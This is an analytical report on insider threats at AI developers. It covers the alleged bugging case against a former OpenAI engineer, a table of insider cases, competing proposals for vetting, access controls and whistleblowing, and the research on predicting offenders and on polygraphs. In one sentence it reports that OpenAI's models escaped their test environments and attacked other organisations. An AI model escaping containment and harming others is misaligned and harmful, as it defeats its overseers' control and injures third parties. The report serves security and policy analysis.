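FBI agents arrested him on 9 October. He had planned to fly to Riyadh with his wife and son three days later on a one-way ticket, according to a prosecution filing quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His family left without him. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought their tickets, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). If OpenAI had found the recorder two weeks later, he would probably have been out of the country.

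#### What he may have taken

OpenAI had dismissed him. In its first public statement, on 13 October, the company said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

In later filings, prosecutors say that he also uploaded files to Dropbox, a file-storage service, and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They also say that they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. These include dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, many touching on what "may be trade secrets", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). Focal News adds that at least one recording involved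 representatives of a foreign government, and that some came with AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content.

The company's statement and the filings can both be true. OpenAI named three kinds of material, none of which includes a product plan, a research memo or a conversation between executives. It did not mention research secrets, which a recorder in that room was best placed to collect. In mid-November, Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, still reported that OpenAI had found no proof that the engineer took source code or customer data.

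The recordings also make OpenAI's detection look less effective. If he was recording meetings throughout September, as prosecutors say, he went unnoticed for about four weeks, and the two days from installation to discovery, though very fast, were only the time one device stayed hidden.

#### Spying or eavesdropping

US officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security. FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, and Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke of an alleged attempt to steal sensitive communications. But the charge is much narrower and carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged espionage or theft of trade secrets.

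The evidence of a foreign connection consists mainly of messages and offers of help. Prosecutors say Alfozan used WhatsApp to discuss Saudi AI projects with a member of the royal family and with communications ministry officials. In May 2026 the royal contact told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100", which usually signals full agreement. An engineer considering a job at home might exchange the same messages as a recruited agent, so the exchange alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

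Magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on 19 October, finding a "significant" risk that he would fail to appear, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay any bond in full, which Tse compared to a blank check. On 24 November, Tse approved Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Alfozan was to provide half the money and three old friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Tse said that a case limited to intercepting conversations did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail, and that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

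The defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that he was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. On 25 November they asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his Saudi ties gave him as much reason to flee as before. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a hearing was set for 3 December. Alfozan's lawyer says he has complied with every condition of his release.

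The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 before Judge Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's trial. Constantin reports that at a hearing in November, Chhabria worried that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should. Prosecutors object to the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, a competitor's model. If a company reports an insider to the police, its confidential material may become evidence, and a judge will decide who can examine it.

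### How the cases came to light

| Case | Alleged or proved act | Time to discovery | What revealed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Copied files on AI chips and data centres | About 19 months | Conference appearance, then a search of old logs | Convicted, January 2026 |
| Ghandali and others, Google | Took files; photographed screens | Not public | Google's security systems | Indicted, February 2026 |
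| Li, xAI | Copied confidential files | 17 days | Review of security logs | Sued, August 2025; temporary work ban |
| Intern, ByteDance | Tampered with training code | Under three months | Not public | Dismissed, August 2024; sued |
| Employee, xAI (May 2025) | Changed Grok's instructions | Within a day | Users of the product | xAI announced new checks |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Recorded meetings | Two days for the device; about four weeks if earlier recordings are his | Staff found the recorder | Pleaded not guilty; trial January 2027 |

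Security software detected two of the six cases. In three others, the first solid clue came when someone noticed a speaker at a conference, a chatbot's odd replies or a gadget behind a television. Investigators mostly used logs afterwards, once they knew whose records to pull. Three of the people had arranged to leave. Li had a new job, and Ding and Alfozan had one-way tickets. This supports the handbook's advice to watch people most closely when they are about to leave.

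Six cases can't support much more than that. They include only people whom somebody noticed and whose employer then went to court or made a statement, so the table doesn't show how many others there are. It probably also understates the usual time to discovery, because it leaves out thefts that take five years to surface or never do. Even in the case with the longest interval, discovery depended on luck. If Ding had not attended that conference, Google might not have looked beyond the December upload.

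None of the six is known to involve the weights of a frontier model, and no public case appears to show an employee of a frontier developer taking them. The closest cases are the two leaks that RAND cites. Meta had shared its model with approved outside researchers before it appeared online in 2023, and Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak on an employee of a customer with early access. CISA's broad definition of an insider covers both approved researchers and customers' employees, though they don't work for the developer. There may be no known cases of employees taking weights because the weights are well guarded and hard to move. But a theft could also go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the thief could keep the copy private.

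## Three views of how AI developers should guard against insiders

Too few cases are public to settle how an AI developer should guard against its own people, and the best-known proposals address different concerns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, fears that foreign governments will recruit or coerce employees. RAND's security researchers worry about how much damage any one person with access could do, whatever the motive. The AI company employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 were mostly worried that their employers could hide a danger and silence the staff who knew about it.

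### Vetting and watching staff

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that advanced AI will decide military competition between states, so intelligence services will spend billions of dollars to get inside AI companies. Much of what they want, he says, is in employees' heads, and private companies lack the powers and experience to resist a state. He concludes that developers should vet, separate and closely monitor the people who know the most, and that they will need the government's help to do it well enough.

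The premise about what employees know matters most for insider risk. Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods make AI training about three times as efficient every year. After several years, an American company's unpublished methods could be worth as much to a Chinese competitor as 10 to 100 times more computing power. A researcher could explain many of these methods in a short conversation.

He still thinks a company can keep such secrets, because perhaps only dozens of its people need the key details of any one breakthrough. He cites quantitative trading firms as a precedent. People told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out such a firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. The example shows that a private company can keep secrets, but not that vetting or monitoring is the reason. High pay, or contracts that delay a move to a competitor, might explain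 it just as well.

Aschenbrenner would go much further to guard against a state that has made AI its top priority. Researchers would need security clearances and work only in rooms built to keep out eavesdroppers. They would face integrity tests and constant monitoring, and have much less freedom to leave. He thinks this requires the government, partly because a company can sue or fire a leaker but cannot threaten one with prison.

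A year later, the consultancy Gladstone AI developed the argument in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which put more weight on coercion. The report drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers and AI researchers. Interviewees described how the Chinese state pressures researchers abroad. It may start by limiting a relative's healthcare or career in China, then seize property or imprison family members. It sometimes also intimidates the researcher in the United States.

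If this is right, an honest and loyal employee can become a thief without any change of character. A background check that looks for debts or past dishonesty would miss this danger, which depends on where the employee's family lives and who can reach them. Harris and Harris therefore want detailed, cross-checked questions about relatives and travel. They also want continuous monitoring of staff and their communications, which could include reviews of personal phones and laptops. They admit such measures slow research and frustrate researchers, but say any government-backed project to build something this dangerous would need them.

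These measures would burden immigrants most. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that immigrants make up well over half of the researchers at frontier developers. The two accept that a project would lose some of its best talent by excluding people. They propose expanding a scheme under which US national laboratories give foreign scientists limited access, and replacing the ordinary clearance process, which their interviewees called too slow and too easy to evade. One expert told them that investigators may not know about a person's criminal record in one county once that person has moved across the country.

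It is much less clear how common such coercion is at AI companies. Harris and Harris conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer, but they rely on unnamed interviewees and have redacted parts of their text. None of the six public cases shows an employee acting under threat, though a coerced employee who was caught might have reason to hide the coercion. The interviews are a good reason to prepare for coercion, even though they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens.

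Others have since made similar demands. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) criticized the US government for celebrating a light-touch plan for AI while Chinese intelligence services were very likely targeting American developers.

### Limiting what any one person can do

RAND's researchers, led by Sella Nevo, also recommend insider risk programs, but they put more trust in the design of the systems that hold the weights. They reason that a company will sometimes trust the wrong person, and that its systems can't distinguish an employee from a hacker who has taken over that employee's computer. But the company controls the machines that hold the weights, so they argue that it should set them up to prevent any one person from copying the weights or altering a model, however trustworthy that person seems.

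In 2024, RAND urged developers to limit access to the weights, put them behind restrictive interfaces, and keep every copy on a small number of monitored systems. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants designers to assume that an attacker has unexpected access, perhaps as an insider or as someone who has studied the system for longer than its developers did. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that every possible way into a system is already a weakness and finding the particular bug is a detail.

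The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to guess at motives. An engineer needs a second person's approval whether they have taken a bribe, the police have threatened their parents, or a hacker controls their laptop. The rule also applies to everyone, so the company doesn't have to treat some employees as more suspect because of where their relatives live.

It can also protect against sabotage. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that sabotage would be enough for a catastrophe even without theft. A colleague who has to approve changes to training code might notice a harmful one. The most ambitious effort of this kind is Thiergart's SL5 task force, which in 2025 had about 40 members from across the industry and hoped to reach its goal within three years.

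Two colleagues can still conspire, and someone has to administer the controls. The bigger difficulty is that researchers carry secrets in their memory, which a company can't put on a guarded server. RAND's first report left out research secrets. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), including Nevo, took them up in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* and listed 44 ways to obtain them. The experts at their workshop were most concerned about human intelligence, which ranges from planted spies to employees who say too much at a conference.

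Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that an undetected foreign agent on the staff learns the secrets of only one compartment. At the fourth of their five levels, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the operating system prevents even an administrator in one compartment from reading files in another. Compartmentalisation works less well if one compartment holds the most important discovery. AI researchers also often need to combine findings from several areas, so some will want access to more than one compartment.

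Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that planted agents remain hard to detect. They describe government-style clearance, which they require only at the highest level, as a more direct but still imperfect defence against them. This brings them somewhat closer to Aschenbrenner's view on research secrets. System design can provide most of the protection for weights, but to protect knowledge a company also has to decide whom to trust.

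### Letting staff speak

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies know far more than the public about what their models can do and how risky they are, but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share what they know with governments. As long as governments did not oversee the companies effectively, they said, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable.

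But confidentiality agreements stopped those employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not solve the problem, the signers wrote, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They concluded that companies should commit to four principles:

- A company should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate by withholding pay that a person has already earned.
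- It should provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It should allow open criticism, provided that people protect trade secrets.
- It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter is about dangers that a company creates, not theft by its staff. It supports an argument about insider risk only if people who feel free to speak will also report weak security and worrying behaviour by colleagues. Some of the best support for this assumption comes from advocates of stricter vetting. Aschenbrenner had written an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security before the company dismissed him, allegedly for leaking. Harris and Harris learned much of what they know about poor security from employees who told them about concerns that managers had brushed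 aside.

A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about a flaw that, in his judgement, would have let any employee take model weights from the company's servers undetected. Colleagues had recorded it in internal documents and on Slack, but he said it went unaddressed for months. His account is uncorroborated. If it is accurate, the company failed to act on a warning that no staff monitoring would have produced.

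In a more recent example, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about inadequate security months before the company's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees were free to speak, but the executives did not listen. The signers of the letter wanted a route to regulators and other outsiders, not only to management, because management can ignore such warnings.

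Monitoring could weaken this safeguard because records that identify a thief can also identify a critic. If a company logs every message, it can find out who wrote to a regulator. Employees can't see how the company uses its logs, so some will assume it is looking for critics and keep quiet. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that AI companies were trying to crack down on technical staff whom they suspected of talking to the government. Dismissals such as those of three OpenAI safety researchers, reported in the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), may also lead the colleagues who remain to keep quiet.

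Support groups try to give worried employees somewhere to take their concerns. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, campaigned in 2025 for AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Its Third Opinion service lets employees question independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information, so that they can learn whether a concern is serious before deciding what to do. Psst, another non-profit, lets tech workers store their concerns in encrypted form, which may allow several people with the same concern to come forward together.

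Such services might even prevent some leaks. An employee who finds the company too secretive has less reason to fall for a recruiter's fake transparency campaign if there is already a trustworthy way to raise concerns. But free speech is a weak defence against trained spies, the insiders Aschenbrenner most fears, because they have no concerns to report and will try not to do anything their colleagues would notice.

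### Where the proposals fit together

A developer could adopt much of all three views. Aschenbrenner wants to require several people to approve any code before it runs, which is RAND's approach. The signers of the "Right to Warn" letter accepted that people should protect trade secrets and first use an adequate anonymous channel where one exists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection among their security measures, at a lower level than behaviour analytics. The table lists some of the measures they add at each level to protect research secrets.

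| Level | Limits on access | Measures that concern staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Security training; exit procedures; whistleblower reporting and protection |
| 3 | Named compartments, each with a list of authorised people | Screening of new hires; behaviour analytics; spot checks |
| 4 | Separate encryption keys; nobody opens the most sensitive material alone | Limits on foreign travel; reporting of relationships; review of publications |
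| 5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | Clearance; no remote work; living quarters on site |

A government project can also combine strict security with protection for dissent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes formal ways to disagree and stronger whistleblower protections within a single central project, and would let technical staff as well as leaders initiate an emergency pause. Harris and Harris want something like the nuclear chain of command to prevent any one person or group from using a very powerful AI system unchecked. That would extend the principle of two-person control from engineers to executives and officials, who are also insiders.

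Serious conflicts begin with the stricter measures. Suppose a researcher believes that managers have hidden bad safety test results from a regulator, and she copies the results as evidence. Software that tracks sensitive files would flag her just as it would flag a spy. The company could reduce this problem by letting her send the evidence through a protected channel that the security team can't read. But a thief could try to use the same channel, so someone independent would have to run it and limit what passes through.

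Compartmentalisation keeps spies from learning about other projects, but also honest colleagues who might have recognised a danger in one of them. If only twelve people know about a risky experiment, only those twelve can raise concerns about it, and their managers can easily guess who did.

### The pressure to move fast

All these proposals take time that developers may not want to give. AsiaOne reports that Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher who doubts that any leading developer will go far enough, wrote of AI leaders that "it is more important to them to move fast than to be secure", even from America's greatest adversaries. Another former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that he guessed executives knew about the danger from China but expected little punishment for poor security, whereas they would lose their power and their chance at glory if they fell behind.

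DePue's remark is too strong to describe everything the companies do. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, according to an unnamed source in the AsiaOne story. Still, a reassignment that may have been temporary slows a company much less than permanent compartments or clearances that take months. The problem isn't purely commercial, either. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security good enough to stop a state would greatly slow both safety research and the work that makes models more capable.

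Aschenbrenner treats the problem as a tragedy of the commons, in which each company acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. Security measures that slow a company by 10 percent might hurt it if its competitors do not accept the same slowdown. But he argues that the country is clearly better off keeping a lead at 90 percent of full speed than having everything stolen. He also expects the government to force a crackdown eventually, which would be more painful for companies that had not prepared.

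His comparison assumes that without better security competitors get everything. Suppose instead that they get only 5 percent of a company's advances. The company keeps 95 percent for itself, and even perfect security would leave it worse off if research slowed by 10 percent. The two options break even when competitors get 10 percent. If the security stops only half of the theft, they break even at about 18 percent. Aschenbrenner's conclusion therefore depends on how much is leaking and how much of it security would stop, neither of which anyone has measured in public. (The calculation also leaves out the danger that a stolen model could be used for an attack, which might justify the cost by itself.)

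The need for speed also limits the other two approaches. Two-person control means waiting for a colleague, who may approve requests without reading them if there are too many. Letting employees speak takes hardly any time, but acting on a warning can delay a release. OpenAI executives told the two employees who had raised security concerns that testing needed to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, The New York Times reported.

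Common rules could remove part of the disadvantage. A separate RAND report on security standards outlines several options, including government-enforced standards for developers of high-risk models, an industry group that certifies its members, and a program that authorises developers to sell to federal agencies. The last would give developers a commercial reason to spend time on security. These measures would let American developers all accept the same delay, as Aschenbrenner's argument requires, but they would not bind competitors in other countries.

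Subsidies and better tools might also help. Harris and Harris point out that falling behind China because of excessive security is just as bad as falling behind because of theft. They therefore want developers, with government support, to build software that makes very secure work less cumbersome. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures were both necessary against the strongest attackers and very costly, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost for a particular organisation.

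### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy an employee should give up for national security, but much of it is about facts. The case for vetting depends on whether a company can spot likely offenders before they have taken anything. If it can't, strict vetting will mostly turn away or alienate people who would never have done harm. RAND's approach depends less on predicting who will offend, but it works only if controls can stop acts in progress, including those that leave few traces, such as photographing a screen or describing a method to a friend.

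How much harm monitoring does is also a factual question. Close surveillance could catch some thieves and still do more harm than good if it drives away good researchers, slows their work or stops them from reporting problems. The case for letting staff speak freely depends heavily on whether a company, a regulator or a court can tell dissent from betrayal when both involve giving confidential information to an outsider.

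Aschenbrenner and RAND both borrow from the insider programs of institutions that have guarded dangerous materials and state secrets for decades. The case for copying these programs depends on whether they have prevented harm by insiders, and whether they would work in a company whose researchers can leave for a competitor at short notice.

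## Can likely offenders be identified in advance?

For decades, researchers have looked for signs that distinguish future thieves and saboteurs from their colleagues, mainly by studying known offenders. They have found patterns that help explain a case in hindsight, but these patterns also fit many people who never do anything wrong. Offenders are also so rare that even a good test would flag mostly innocent employees.

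### What researchers found in known cases

CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon, found different patterns for theft and sabotage. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) examined 48 cases in which insiders stole confidential information from US organisations. In 56 percent of them, the insider stole material within a month of resigning. In 79 percent, the material came from the insider's own area of work, and in almost half the insider had helped to create it. Only 23 percent of the cases showed signs of job dissatisfaction.

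In 27 of the cases, the insider acted mostly alone and often seemed to feel entitled to the material. More than a third of these insiders had no particular use for it and took it in case they ever needed it. In the other 21 cases, a leader recruited insiders for a larger plan, such as starting a rival company. These plots took more preparation and lying, which gave the employer more chances to notice. Employers had fewer chances to notice the lone thieves because they usually had permission to open the files, planned very little and often behaved as if they were doing nothing wrong. An engineer who takes home training code he wrote might not behave differently from other engineers before copying it.

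Grievances are much more prominent in sabotage. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of CERT and the US Secret Service, describes a system administrator who resented his shrinking role at a defence manufacturer whose network he had built. He moved critical software onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company dismissed him for abusing his coworkers, code he had planted deleted the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. According to the Secret Service, a negative event at work triggered most of the study's 49 cases, which dated from 1996 to 2002.

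CERT's researchers later wrote, in a book chapter published by InformIT, that they had found one very distinct pattern in almost every sabotage case but nothing as clear for theft of intellectual property. That pattern is less useful to AI developers because their insiders are more often accused of theft. Of the six public cases described earlier, ByteDance's is the only one in which the employer has described a grievance.

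The US Defense Department founded a research centre, now known as PERSEREC, in 1986, after the Navy radioman John Walker was found to have spied for 20 years. PERSEREC's first report on American spies, in 1992, covered 117 people. Its fourth, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), describes 209 who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Among the 67 who began in 1990 or later, money was a motive for 28 percent and divided loyalties for 22 percent. About two-thirds received no payment, so a search for unexplained wealth would have missed them.

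Herbig's figures also show how quickly a profile can go out of date. Of the spies who began in the 1980s, 55 percent were under 30, and many were young servicemen. Of those who began later, only 16 percent were under 30, and half were 40 or older. Investigators who relied on the 1980s cases to decide whom to watch would have focused on the wrong age group in the 1990s.

### The critical-path model

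The best-known attempt to combine such findings is the critical-path model. Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published it in the CIA's journal. They argue that risk builds up as several kinds of trouble accumulate, in roughly this order:

- **Predispositions** are what a person brings to the job. They include psychiatric or alcohol problems, difficulty getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, and ties to people with hostile or competing interests.
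- **Stressors** are events that put pressure on such a person, such as a bereavement, debt or a bad performance review.
- **Concerning behaviour** is what colleagues and managers might notice at work, such as arguments, unexplained absences, security violations or unreported foreign travel.
- **A poor organisational response** makes matters worse. Managers may ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly, or dismiss the person abruptly without considering what they might do next.

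Shaw and Sellers use Chelsea Manning as an example. Manning had a troubled childhood and links to hackers before joining the Army, and was bullied and struggled there. Concerning behaviour included posting a video of the inside of a secure facility on YouTube and reacting violently to a performance review. The Army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge Manning. It later took away Manning's weapon but did not remove Manning's access to classified files.

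The model has a practical advantage over a list of warning signs because it includes things an employer can change. An employee with debts and a grievance may never do harm if a manager deals with the grievance fairly. Shaw and Sellers stress that most people with the predispositions never become offenders, and that good management can take someone off the path.

But the model assumes that offenders were already troubled. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people" do not commit hostile insider acts. The model therefore does not account for an honest employee whom a foreign state coerces, which is the danger that Gladstone AI's interviewees described.

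Shaw and Sellers write that the science of determining security risks is in its infancy, and that its ability to predict who will cause harm is "not well established". They offer their model mainly as a way to assess employees who have already come to the attention of security staff. They also suggest that intelligence officers could use the same scores to choose whom to recruit as agents. If an AI developer kept a file ranking its researchers by vulnerability, that file would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service that stole it.

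### Why the signs predict so little

All these studies began with known offenders, who may differ from those nobody has caught. Someone who argues with managers and breaks small rules attracts attention, so investigators are more likely to discover a theft by that person than one by a quiet, well-liked colleague. The grievances and odd behaviour in the case files may therefore partly reflect which offenders get caught. Herbig acknowledges that some spies have undoubtedly gone undetected, and Moore and colleagues warn that nobody can confidently generalise from their 48 cases to all thefts of the same kind.

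The collections also depend on which cases companies disclose and authorities pursue. CERT's theft study includes only cases that reached a US court. Keeney and colleagues found their cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and note that companies often keep sabotage quiet to avoid bad publicity. Herbig's sample changed partly because prosecutors began treating more leaks and export violations as forms of espionage, so a trend in the data can reflect a change in prosecution.

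Hindsight causes a different problem. Keeney and colleagues traced each case backwards from the damage to the moment when the insider first had the idea. This is a sensible way to learn how an attack happened, but an investigator who already knows the outcome will find meaning in ordinary events. Shaw and Sellers discuss the travels of Ana Montes, a US defence analyst who spied for Cuba, as a possible sign of risk. These included summers with her family in Puerto Rico, a US territory, and a university year in Madrid. She may have been recruited in Madrid, but thousands of American students spend a year in Europe and do not become spies.

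To judge how well a warning sign predicts who will offend, researchers need to know how common it is among innocent people, and few studies include a comparison group. Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished analysis in which 78 percent of insiders had a bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government. If 60 percent of their innocent colleagues had also had one, learning that an employee had a bad experience at work would raise the chance that he was a spy by less than a third, for example from 10 in 10,000 to 13 in 10,000.

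Researchers working on the critical-path model have since turned it into a scored index and tried it in a pilot study. Known offenders scored 51.7 on average, people referred for investigation 27.0, and employees believed to be trustworthy 14.8. This is better evidence than case histories alone, but it's a weak test of prediction. The offenders were scored from archives, after investigators had already examined their lives in detail. People referred for investigation may also have been referred for the very behaviour that the index counts. A proper test would score thousands of employees now and wait years to see who offends. It would need such a large group because so few would offend.

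Recent reviews suggest that these problems persist. Lang (2022), the director of PERSEREC, drew on more than 35 years of research and concluded that understanding of some insider threats had improved but significant gaps remained. In *SoK*, Saddiqa and Ruohonen (2025) systematically reviewed research on the psychology of insider threats and found it still underdeveloped and in need of stronger theory. In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer write that many customary practices in personnel security have only a limited basis in evidence and that practitioners struggle to find valid signs of emerging risk. The evidence for software that monitors activity is also weak. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (2026), a review of 131 studies, found that most had tested their methods on unrealistic data that inflated the results.

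### How many flagged people would be guilty

Suppose researchers did find a good test. Its value would still depend on the base rate, the share of employees who are offenders.

Take a company with N employees and a base rate of p. It has Np offenders and N(1 − p) innocent employees. If the test catches a share s of the offenders, it flags sNp of them. If it also flags a share f of the innocent employees, that adds fN(1 − p) false positives. Dividing the guilty people flagged by everyone flagged, and cancelling N, gives:

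**share of flagged people who are guilty = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))**

If six of an AI developer's 6,000 employees intend to steal from it, the base rate is 1 in 1,000. A test that catches 80 percent of offenders and wrongly flags only 1 percent of innocent people would be far better than anything in the research on personality or stress. It would flag about five of the six offenders and 60 of the 5,994 innocent employees, so only about 7 percent of the people flagged would be offenders.

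The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time. The fractions are averages over many such companies.

| Assumptions | Offenders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 offend; s = 80%, f = 1% | 4.8 | 60 | 7% |
| Test catches every offender | 6 | 60 | 9% |
| Test flags only 0.1% of innocent people | 4.8 | 6 | 44% |
| Only 1 in 10,000 offend | 0.5 | 60 | 0.8% |

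Catching every offender would barely improve the list of flagged employees, because almost everyone on it would still be innocent. Reducing false positives helps much more. But for even half the flagged employees to be guilty, the test could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 1,250 innocent employees. If 1 in 10,000 employees were offenders, the limit would be about 1 in 12,500.

Repeating the test makes the problem worse. If the company ran it every month and each month's errors were independent, about 680 innocent employees would be flagged at least once in a year. The errors would probably not be independent, so the test would flag fewer people but flag some of them repeatedly. For example, an engineer who works at night and often travels to see family abroad could look suspicious every month.

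Nobody knows the true base rate at an AI developer, and the few public cases can't supply it.

Surveys by security companies measure how common insider incidents are, which doesn't show whether likely offenders can be identified in advance. SpyCloud's *Insider Threat Pulse Report 2025* (2025) reports that 56 percent of organisations had an insider incident in the past year. The company surveyed 100 security leaders and counted negligent employees, such as those who click on phishing links, as well as malicious ones. Gardner and colleagues cite a Ponemon Institute survey in which 60 percent of organisations had at least twenty incidents a year, and a malicious insider cost an average of $756,760 per incident. The surveys come from different years and samples, but a gap this large suggests that the results depend heavily on who is asked and what counts as an incident.

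Even a perfect survey of this kind would not supply p. A company with 200 employees and one with 200,000 each count once if they have had an incident, and neither can report a theft it never noticed. A board may fund an insider risk program because of the average cost per incident, but that figure doesn't help identify likely offenders.

### What happened when the government used polygraphs

This arithmetic applies to the polygraph tests that US agencies have long used to screen staff. A polygraph records physical reactions such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence, with a particular focus on the Energy Department, whose laboratories work on nuclear weapons.

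The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An examiner who lowers the threshold for failing people catches more spies but also fails more loyal employees.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
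| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

With the low threshold, the agency would have to investigate about 200 loyal employees for every spy. With the high threshold, it would miss eight of the ten spies but could still truthfully say that the test classified more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly.

These numbers probably overstate how accurate the polygraph is in screening. The median accuracy index in the National Research Council's laboratory datasets was 0.86, and the council expected real screening to be less accurate. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy involved specific incidents, usually mock crimes, so participants knew which act the questions were about. Screening questions are broader, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information. An honest person might worry about a careless remark,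 while a trained spy might know how to control the reactions that the machine records. The council called the evidence for security screening "scanty and scientifically weak".

Screening job applicants is harder still, because the examiner has to predict future behaviour from past behaviour of a different kind. For example, an applicant who lies about having used drugs won't necessarily become a spy.

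The council did see some use for polygraphs. People may confess during the test, and some who are planning to spy may decide not to apply for the job. These benefits depend on people believing that the polygraph works, whether or not it does. The same belief can do harm if managers relax other precautions because everyone has passed.

Congress told the Energy Department to revamp its polygraph program in light of the report. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the screening to ending it. AI developers have less choice because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States from using lie detectors to screen applicants or staff. A government-run AI project would not face the same restriction.

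### Flags as a reason to look closer

Defenders of screening can reply that a flag can lead to further checks instead of punishment. Doctors also use imperfect tests, then give a better test to patients who test positive. A company with 65 flagged employees could check each of them cheaply and discreetly, and act only on what it found.

The arithmetic supports this reply if a good second check exists. Suppose an analyst spends four hours checking each of the 65 people from the invented company, and her check keeps 90 percent of the offenders on the list and clears 95 percent of the innocent people. About four offenders and three innocent employees remain, so the guilty share rises from 7 percent to almost 60 percent. This takes her about six and a half weeks, which a large AI developer could easily staff.

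But the second check has to use different evidence. If it relies on the same unusual hours and foreign travel that caused the first flag, the same innocent people will look suspicious again. The council pointed out that medicine can follow a poor screening test with a more accurate one, but that no such test exists for finding spies. It therefore recommended that agencies, if they used the polygraph at all, treat a failed test only as a reason to start a detailed investigation.

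Whether a better check exists depends on what set off the flag. If someone copied thousands of files, an analyst can trace where the files went. If a colleague reports hearing about a plan to steal something, an investigator can ask for details and look for preparations. Such reports may be available surprisingly often. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of insider attacks in banking and finance in which other people knew specific details of the insider's plans in 31 percent of cases.

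A flag based on personality or stress gives an investigator no specific act to check. If an employee has debts, a divorce and a bad review, the investigator will confirm all three. He may find no sign of theft, but that doesn't show she won't steal later. Identifying offenders in advance is difficult mainly because the evidence that could best separate them from innocent people usually doesn't exist until they begin to prepare or act.

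Investigating someone can also do harm. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose employer dismissed him for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. He was guilty of the original offence, but an innocent employee could resent such treatment just as much. The formula leaves out the wider harm that suspicion does to staff.

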